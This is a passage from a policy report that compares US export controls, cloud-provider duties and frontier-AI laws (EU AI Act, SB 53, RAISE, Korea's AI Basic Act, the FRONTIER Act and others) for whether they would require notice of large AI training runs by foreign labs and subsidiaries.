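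On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, made the law's status even more confusing. It found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). GAO could not force BIS to enforce anything, so the practical effect was probably small.

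BIS answered the question about subsidiaries on May 31 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the 2023 requirement still applied to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the chips were going. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that the guidance does not define "bona fide" operators.

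The estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips reached Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries during that year rests on one unnamed source, so the number is uncertain. Tolomia also reports that an anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington before BIS acted. Nvidia said the guidance did not change its position because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. If so, the largest supplier should not have been confused. Resellers and server makers may have been confused, or some may have known the rule and ignored it. The available figures don't show which explanation is right.

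This history shows that an ultimate-parent test requires a seller to investigate the buyer's owners, and that sellers may stop doing so when they think the government will not enforce the rule. It does not show that the test fails. A reporting duty on a US parent would not have quite the same problem, because the parent knows which companies it owns, while a chip exporter has to work out who owns a customer in Malaysia.

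BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, extended the test to companies that use large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, had warned in May that Chinese shell companies could still order advanced chips directly from manufacturers such as TSMC. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule narrows the ways manufacturers can clear such orders, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is.

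### The 50% affiliates rule

BIS also tried a test based purely on ownership. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that need licences for US goods, but an unlisted subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. It also covered companies owned to the same extent by parties on a list of military end users or by some parties under US sanctions.

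The compliance-data company Kharon explains that listed companies' shares are added together. If one listed company owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%, C is restricted because the total is 50%. If C owns half of company D, D is restricted too, although the listed companies' combined economic share of D is only 25%. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot work out the percentage must get a licence.

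The rule has no separate control test. A listed party with 49% could run the company without triggering the automatic restriction, though the law firm Dorsey (2025) notes that BIS treats control as a warning sign that an exporter should investigate. Adding up shares would also be less useful for a reporting duty, because regulators would still need to specify who files. For example, two US companies with 30% and 20% of a Norwegian lab would together reach 50%, but that total doesn't determine which of them should report.

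There is little evidence of how well the affiliates rule works, because it was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

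### Manus and the nationality of a company that moves

States may disagree about a company that has changed countries, as the case of Manus shows. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Butterfly Effect rebranded Manus as a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

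Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the announcement and later blocked the deal on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the deal was legal but eventually gave in. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that Manus was operating independently under its original founders by September.

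A headquarters test would have made Manus Singaporean when Meta bought it, but China still undid the sale. Manus's founders, its early work and the company that developed it all had links to China. A government with enough influence over the people or companies involved may not need to prove a developer's nationality. Manus is only a partial comparison, though, because China was reviewing a sale, not asking for a report on a training run.

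Under an ultimate-parent test, a change of owner can also change whether a reporting duty covers a developer. An American duty with such a test would have covered a large training run by Manus in Singapore while Meta owned the company, but not before the purchase or after the separation. The rule should therefore specify when ownership counts, for example at any time during the run, so that a sale halfway through does not cancel the duty.

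### What would it cost to leave?

Using a foreign subsidiary costs little if the company already has one for other reasons. Re-incorporating the whole group abroad is far more expensive. When a US group does this, the new foreign parent is generally still taxed as a US company under section 7874 of the US tax code if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it because of their former shares. Groups with substantial business in the new country are exempt. The example company would probably not qualify for this exemption if it moved to Norway, because its staff are mostly in California.

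The shareholders might also owe tax on the exchange of their shares, and US law generally bars federal agencies from awarding contracts to companies that have moved abroad in this way. The company would need to transfer agreements with cloud providers, customers and investors, some of whom could refuse or ask for better terms. To move its headquarters as well, it would have to persuade key researchers to leave California.

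A developer that moved its headquarters abroad could also find chips harder to get. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, subject to reporting requirements. A company that moved its headquarters to Norway would lose this exemption. A Norwegian subsidiary of the Delaware company would keep it, as would a re-incorporated company whose real headquarters stayed in California.

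Avoiding the paperwork would not justify these costs, though a company might leave if it already wanted to move for tax or political reasons. The subsidiary gap matters more in practice because a developer can escape the duty that way without intending to.

As Section 7874 suggests, a reporting rule could also ignore a re-incorporation when largely the same shareholders own the company before and after. This would help against a company that had moved its headquarters too, because an ultimate-parent test would no longer cover it.

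### Would control tests provoke host states?

Host states have objected before when the US applied its rules to foreign companies under American control. In the 1960s, the US government told Fruehauf, an American manufacturer, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers intended for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, which in 1965 appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the contract. A 1996 European Union regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, including those on Cuba, and the EU added the US sanctions on Iran in 2018. US law can therefore require a European subsidiary to stop a transaction while European law forbids it to comply.

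In a more recent case, the United States was willing to suspend an ownership test, the affiliates rule, to get something it wanted more. China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths in exchange for the one-year suspension of the rule (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). When BIS extended its suspension in November 2026, China extended its own suspension of measures against 16 US entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

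But these disputes concerned trade that one government wanted to stop, whereas a report about a training run does not prevent the subsidiary from doing anything. The 1987 Restatement on foreign relations law made a similar distinction. Under it, a state ordinarily may not regulate foreign companies just because its nationals own them, but may in some circumstances direct the parent on matters such as accounting and disclosure to investors. A US duty requiring the Delaware parent to report information it already has fits that exception fairly well. An order to the Norwegian subsidiary to file directly with BIS would fit less well.

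Norway might still object if the reports described the security of a data centre on its territory or work done for its government. It would be more likely to object if BIS used its follow-up questions to pressure the subsidiary into changing how it trained the model. BIS could reduce this risk by first asking the parent only for the developer's name, the size and dates of the run and the location of the computers, and by discussing more sensitive questions with the Norwegian government.

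## Would a duty on cloud providers or chip exporters close the gap?

The BIS proposal apparently did not cover a Norwegian lab training in Virginia or Sweden, and perhaps not an American company's Norwegian subsidiary. These developers still need computers, which often come from an American company. A government can therefore place the reporting duty on the cloud provider that rents out the machines or the exporter that sells the chips.

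The United States has tried both. The cloud duty would have required providers to report foreign developers' training runs to the government, but it never took effect. The chip rule has been in force since November 19, 2026, but it mostly gives the government information about who has the chips, not what those holders train with them.

### The duty on cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) of the White House order required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules for US providers of "Infrastructure as a Service", which rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. A provider would have to report when a foreign person used its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

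Commerce's proposal, published on January 29, 2024, would have required more than this minimum. Providers would have had to report within 15 days of a transaction or of learning about it. The report would have had to estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates, and describe how the customer protected the weights. For a 90-day run, it would usually have arrived in the first weeks, or before the start if the customer had booked early.

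The definition of a US provider came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021. It includes any US person who offers such a service, with "US person" defined much as in the BIS proposal. The machines can be anywhere, so a Delaware cloud company would have had to report foreign customers who rented computing power at its data centre in Norway.

Providers often sell through separate companies abroad. The order treated some of these as "foreign resellers", meaning foreign persons who open an account with a US provider and pass the service on to others. The provider had to forward its resellers' reports of foreign customers' training runs to Commerce, and cut off any reseller that did not report them. A Norwegian subsidiary that resold its American parent's computing power would fit this definition, but one that owned its own data centre and needed no account with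 the parent would fit it less well.

Section 4.2(d) added identity checks that would require resellers to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses it used to manage the account. Commerce had to avoid placing an undue burden on resellers and could exempt those that followed good security practices.

### Why the cloud duty left out American customers

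The cloud duty had a different legal basis from the reporting duty on developers. President Biden's letter to Congress, printed with the White House order, cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law lets a president regulate certain transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The emergency dated from 2015 and concerned cyberattacks. The law would have been poorly suited to regulating computer rentals between American companies. Covering those rentals was also less necessary, because American developers had to report their own runs under section 4.2(a).

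The two duties would therefore have covered different runs. This table compares the BIS proposal with the cloud duty in the order, assuming that each run meets the thresholds:

| Who trains, and on whose computers | Developer's duty under the BIS proposal | Cloud provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian lab, US provider's cluster in Virginia | Apparently none | Provider reports |
| Norwegian lab, US provider's cluster in Sweden | None | Provider reports |
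| Delaware company's Norwegian subsidiary, US provider's cluster in Norway | Unclear | Provider reports |
| Delaware company, US provider's cluster in Norway | Company reports | None |
| Norwegian lab, Norwegian provider's cluster in Norway | None | None |
| Delaware company's Norwegian subsidiary, its own cluster in Norway | Unclear | None |

The cloud duty would have covered the Norwegian lab in Sweden, which no American duty based on nationality or territory could cover. It would also have covered the Norwegian subsidiary without anyone having to decide whether the parent was "conducting" the run. But in both cases, the developer would have had to rent from an American company.

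A foreign developer with an office in the United States might have avoided both duties. Under the 2021 definition, a Norwegian company with an office in Virginia is arguably a "person located in the United States", so its cloud provider would not have to report it as foreign. The BIS proposal included only individuals in that category, so the company would not have to report itself either.

The order's interim thresholds also left room for evasion. A provider had to report a run only if it both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's cluster threshold. A Norwegian lab could rent 80,000 of the example's chips for 113 days, instead of 100,000 for 90, and do the same amount of training on a cluster below the threshold, so its provider would have nothing to report. Commerce's proposal left the technical conditions to later rules, which could have removed the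 cluster requirement.

Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs but did not affect the 2021 order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Those checks could help a regulator find out who rented a cluster, but not what the customer was training.

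### How export law follows a chip

US export law applies to goods and technology. A seller may need a licence to send an advanced chip out of the United States. The buyer may need another to send it to a third country (a "reexport"), or to change who uses it or how it is used within the same foreign country (an "in-country transfer"). The law also covers some chips made abroad with American technology. A Malaysian company can therefore have obligations to BIS even if it has never dealt with an American company.

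For years, this law did not cover renting computing power. BIS took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a chip stayed in Malaysia while a customer in Beijing used it over the internet, nobody had exported the chip to Beijing. Chinese labs that trained abroad relied on this distinction.

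BIS came closer to regulating training itself in January 2025, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Alongside worldwide chip licensing, the rule introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The threshold for this control was 10^26 operations, the same as in the reporting duty.

The control on weights would also have affected cloud providers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes guidance under which a provider could be aiding a violation if its customer exported a controlled model without a licence. A provider facing that risk was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. A Norwegian lab training in Virginia would normally want to take its weights home, so its provider would have had to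 ask about the model as well as the number of chips.

BIS never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the agency began to withdraw it on May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the control on weights.

### The rule of November 2026

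Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule now in force, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

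A volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. BIS decides on applications case by case. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) adds that this exemption applies only to computing used exclusively for that purpose and has its own reporting requirements.

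The duty can also arise long after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips to serve local banks, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing. The operator now needs a licence, although the chips have not moved and the original seller did nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

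An operator cannot avoid the new test by dividing its chips between sites if the sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike the cluster definitions of 2023 and 2024, the test depends on how the sites work together, so it can also cover training over slow links. It gives operators a reason to put their Chinese customers on separate machines, which Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider.

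The duty is to obtain a licence, not to report training. An operator has to contact BIS only if it has, or plans to have, customers from the listed countries. If the Norwegian lab or the Delaware company rents the same 1,000 chips, this part of the rule requires nothing, however large the model.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP combines the speed of a chip with the length of the numbers it processes:

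TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The factor of 2 counts multiplying and adding as separate operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same.

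The November threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100 chips:

| | November 2026 rule | Cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of H100 chips | 760 | 100,000 |
| Peak operations per second, 16-bit | 7.5 × 10^17 | 10^20 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation | About ten years | About 29 days |

The new threshold is about 130 times lower because BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them. A cluster of 760 chips is far too slow for a training run of 10^26 operations, but it could fine-tune an existing model or answer many users' questions.

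BIS used a higher limit for a related purpose in the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient, an amount BIS considered too small to be a significant security risk. That is about 1,700 H100 chips, more than twice the new threshold. The two limits are only roughly comparable, because the older one applied to yearly shipments and the new one applies to what a data centre provides to particular customers.

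The low threshold makes it hard for a Chinese company to hide a large run by renting from many providers. The company would need about 32,000 of the example's chips to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If it stayed within the limit at each provider, it would have to rent from at least 43 providers. It would also have to connect their machines to train one model, and the machines might then count as linked data centres anyway.

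### The exemption for American companies

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent is the part of the rule closest to a reporting duty on American developers abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports, rather than the American company that receives the chips.

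Suppose the Delaware company builds the example cluster in Malaysia. A manufacturer can ship the 12,500 servers without a licence if it makes the required report. BIS could then learn that an American company was acquiring 100,000 chips in Malaysia. The 2024 cluster duty would have required the company itself to report nearly the same information, but the seller has less reason to hide the site. The licence requirement depends on the type of chip, not on the size of the cluster, so the reports should also cover sites far below the 2024 threshold.

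But the seller usually doesn't know what the buyer will do with the chips. It can report only which chips it sold, to whom and where it sent them. The report also covers only the shipment, so the buyer could start a large run two years after delivery without anyone having to send BIS a new report.

Renting makes the information even less useful. If a Malaysian operator buys the chips, the operator is probably the end user under export law, and it needs a licence because it is not American. Its application would give BIS information about the operator and the site, but not necessarily about an American developer that rents the machines a year later.

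If the company builds its cluster in Norway, there is no report, because Norway is not one of the five countries and the seller needs neither a licence nor the exemption. Washington can learn from the five countries' reports where some American-owned chips are, but the reports were never meant to show where American companies train.

### Ways around the two duties

The cloud duty and the chip rule have different weaknesses, so a method that defeats one may not defeat the other.

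| Method | Cloud duty in the 2023 order | Chip rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from a non-American provider | Works | Does not work if the chips are covered |
| Use chips made without American technology | Does not work if the provider is American | Works |
| Use chips already installed abroad | Does not work if the provider is American | May work if the operator needs no new chips |
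| Rent chips inside the United States | Does not work | Appears to work |
| Give a false identity | Works until someone finds out | Works until someone finds out |

Renting from a Norwegian provider would have been the easiest way to avoid the cloud duty. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, which limits the choice of providers for a very large run, but a developer needs only one suitable cluster. The chip rule does cover the Norwegian provider, because its Nvidia chips remain subject to US export law.

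A developer could avoid the chip rule by using chips that US export law doesn't cover. Buying from a foreign brand is not always enough, since the law covers many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. The rule is harder to enforce in China, where a company can train at home on Chinese chips and so needs neither an American exporter nor a foreign data centre.

Chips already in place raise a legal problem. BIS requires data centres that were already serving companies from the listed countries to obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but less serious for one that plans to use its present machines until they wear out.

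The rule also seems not to cover chips inside the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company renting that data centre's machines would apparently not trigger the new licence requirement, although the cloud duty was written for such customers.

False identities are a problem for any rule that depends on knowing the customer, and investigations can take a long time. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department later took over, and its criminal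 investigation was still open in November 2026. Even if Commerce began on the last day of 2024, a developer could have completed the 90-day example run seven times by November 2026.

Politics can cause further delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to protect relations with China.

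### What industry objects to, and how the government replies

Cloud companies outside the United States mainly fear losing customers. Before BIS issued the rule, Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), which quotes the reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". After BIS issued the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). A supplier that fears penalties may therefore demand more from its customers than the law requires.

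The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the BIS rule's statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026 "significant but contestable". This objection has some force, because BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let it put the rule into effect without taking comments first.

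Host countries want to keep both American chips and Chinese customers. EconoTimes reports that Singapore's government is discussing the scope of the rule with Washington and looking for ways to preserve access for legitimate businesses. Malaysia pointed out that it has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects companies in the region to find it "progressively harder" to work with both sides. BIS has warned that it may restrict imports or chip exports for countries that tolerate evasion.

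The government replies that the rule only brings remote use into line with existing limits on shipping chips. If a Chinese company may not buy a chip for its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, it should not be able to rent the same chip from a neighbouring data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that it still wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate business (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, supported the rule as a way to close loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

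This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is arbitrary, but it does not help operators that relied on the old advice. The complaint about lost business would also be weaker against a reporting duty, because an operator can keep serving a customer it reports, while a licence requirement can stop it from doing so. Some developers would still prefer a provider that did not tell the US government about their plans, so American providers could lose a few secretive customers if the duty applied only to them.

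### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer power over cloud computing. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. ABC News reported in mid-November 2026 that the bill had passed the House, while senators were working on other chip bills. The bill has not become law, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

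BIS has already acted, but its November rule depends on someone exporting, reexporting or transferring a chip. By covering remote access, the bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself. This would strengthen its authority over installed chips and could let it cover machines inside the United States. The bill would expand the government's power to restrict access, but it would not by itself require anyone to report a training run.

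### Could a chip licence require a report on training?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already asks for information in return for permission to export. In January 2026 it eased its policy on selling some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an applicant that wants the easier review to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The applicant must also show that the buyer will screen its customers and control their access to the chips, including for training.

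BIS could add a condition about training itself, such as requiring any data centre that receives chips under a licence to report every customer's run above 10^26 operations, whatever the customer's nationality. It could also require a similar report from the company using the chips as a condition of the exemption for American companies in the five countries. The Delaware company would then have to report a run on its own cluster in Malaysia, and so would its Malaysian subsidiary, because the exemption already depends on who the ultimate parent is.

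Neither condition would cover the example run in Norway, because BIS would have to attach the condition to a licence, and chips sent to Norway generally don't need one. BIS would first have to extend licensing to Norway and other close allies. The AI Diffusion Rule set up licensing on that scale, and BIS abandoned it after protests from industry and allied governments.

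## Do duties tied to doing business in a country reach further?

A market-based duty, which binds a developer because it does business in a country or offers its model there, can cover a Norwegian lab that trains on a Norwegian provider's cluster. Neither the BIS proposal nor the cloud duty would have covered that lab.

Most laws since 2024 on frontier AI (the most capable models) tie duties to doing business in a country. They cover more developers than a rule based on nationality or territory, but they usually require information about a finished model, often on the day of its release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks but need not mention any particular training run.

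### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A "provider" can also be a company that has someone else develop a model and then offers it under its own name. If the US company in the example ordered its model from a Norwegian lab and sold it in France, it would be a provider regardless of who had "conducted" the run.

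Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US order. The example cluster would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that books 100,000 chips for 90 days knows before it starts that the model will meet the condition. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission if it is above the threshold. Of the laws in force, this comes closest to requiring notice of a run.

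The notice may still contain little about the run. The provider has to show that the model meets the condition, and an estimate of the compute is enough for that. Article 52 does not require the provider to say where the computers are or when training will start and end. Providers must also keep technical documentation that covers training time and energy use, which the Commission can request, but it does not have to include the location either.

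Whether the duty applies during training is also open to argument. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that it is not yet a provider. But the words about a condition that "will be met" would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. This reply is strong against a company that has planned a European launch date, but weaker against one that has not decided whether to offer the model in Europe.

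Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation and answers the Commission's questions. Since the appointment is due only before release, the Commission may have no one in Europe to ask while the model is still in training.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

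California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The act defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database. The definition doesn't refer to nationality, place or market.

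Read literally, SB 53 would cover a Norwegian lab with no connection to California. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, and California courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state. A court would probably look for some link, such as customers or staff in California.

A developer becomes subject to SB 53 when it starts training, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started. Its first duty concerning a particular model is to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, that is, makes it available to a third party. Developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Any frontier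 developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The text the legislature had passed earlier that year applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. This wording combines territory with market, because it could cover a model if a few engineers developed it in Manhattan or a few customers used it in the state. As amended, the act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue test of $500 million, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and requires large developers to file statements about themselves with a new state office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

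Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the subjects the three laws share, but not notice of planned training runs. The institute defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason not to prescribe how developers train, but a weaker reason to leave out notice of runs. A developer could give two dates and an estimate of the number of operations in a few lines, without changing the training.

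### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, which makes effects within the country a statutory ground for jurisdiction. A Norwegian lab with users in Korea could be covered even if it had no office, computer or contract there.

The act's safety duties apply to AI systems whose training exceeds a threshold the government has set by decree at 10^26 operations. The decree also sets conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The company must identify and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a way to respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Those results need not include the dates or location of a training run.

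Larger foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea. The size tests are based on worldwide revenue, revenue from AI services, and an average of at least a million Korean users a day. A new lab could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations before it met any of these tests.

### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

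Interstate commerce is trade between US states, and foreign commerce is trade between the United States and other countries. The Delaware company is in interstate commerce if it has customers across the United States, even if all its chips are in Norway. A Norwegian lab is in foreign commerce if it sells to Americans, but probably not if it sells only in Europe.

The bill's duties increase with the developer's size, which it measures over 36 months and together with affiliates:

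| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Public report on each new model by the time of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, and a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which reports at least every six months |

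None of these duties requires notice of a training run. Registration comes closest, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file at the Commerce Department. But the statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. The company renews it once a year, or earlier if those details change or the company transfers ownership of a model, but does not have to update it when starting a new run.

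A developer has 90 days to file after it first qualifies as large, so a newcomer might not have to register before its first run is over. If the example run made the company a frontier developer, the deadline would fall around the time training ended.

The definitions also make it uncertain whether a model counts while it is still in training. A frontier model has to be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a half-trained model has not yet been made available or used. The reference to developers that have "initiated the training" suggests that the sponsors wanted to include models still in training, but the two definitions are hard to reconcile.

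The size tests would exclude some foreign labs from the fuller duties. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the example run costs about $432 million, so a Norwegian lab with no other large expense would be about $568 million short of the second tier. Even the $432 million might not count, because the bill includes only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and a Norwegian lab that pays a Norwegian cloud company could argue that the payment did not involve American trade.

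The federal bill's treatment of affiliates also needs correction. SB 53 treats companies that a developer controls "directly or indirectly" as affiliates, but the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would make a wholly owned Norwegian subsidiary an affiliate only if another company stood between it and the Delaware parent, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

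The bill does cover a model that two companies train in stages, because it counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning by the developer. If a foreign affiliate used 9 × 10^25 operations and the US parent added 3 × 10^25, the parent's model would be above the threshold. SB 53 counts training in almost the same way but also refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so the parent could argue that it used only 3 × 10^25 itself. Splitting the training this way would not avoid the EU's 10^25 threshold, since each stage exceeds it.

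The July version would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Either order could stop a run in progress. But the Secretary would first have to know about the run, and the government would depend on auditors, incident reports or someone inside the company to find out.

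### The revised bill, MONITOR and SAFE

Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals appeared in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

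They differ most in when the government would become involved:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to examine developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally.

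In the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, these checks concern models, and none of the three bills is described as requiring companies to announce a training run. The SAFE draft could lead to such a requirement indirectly. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to make companies specify and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the "inputs" to developing them, an obvious one being computing power. To enforce such a limit, the centre would need to know what a company planned to train, and it could ask for a schedule of runs. Evaluators working inside the company would probably hear about a large run anyway, though perhaps not if a separate subsidiary in Oslo ran it.

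Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, the example company could finish six consecutive 90-day runs.

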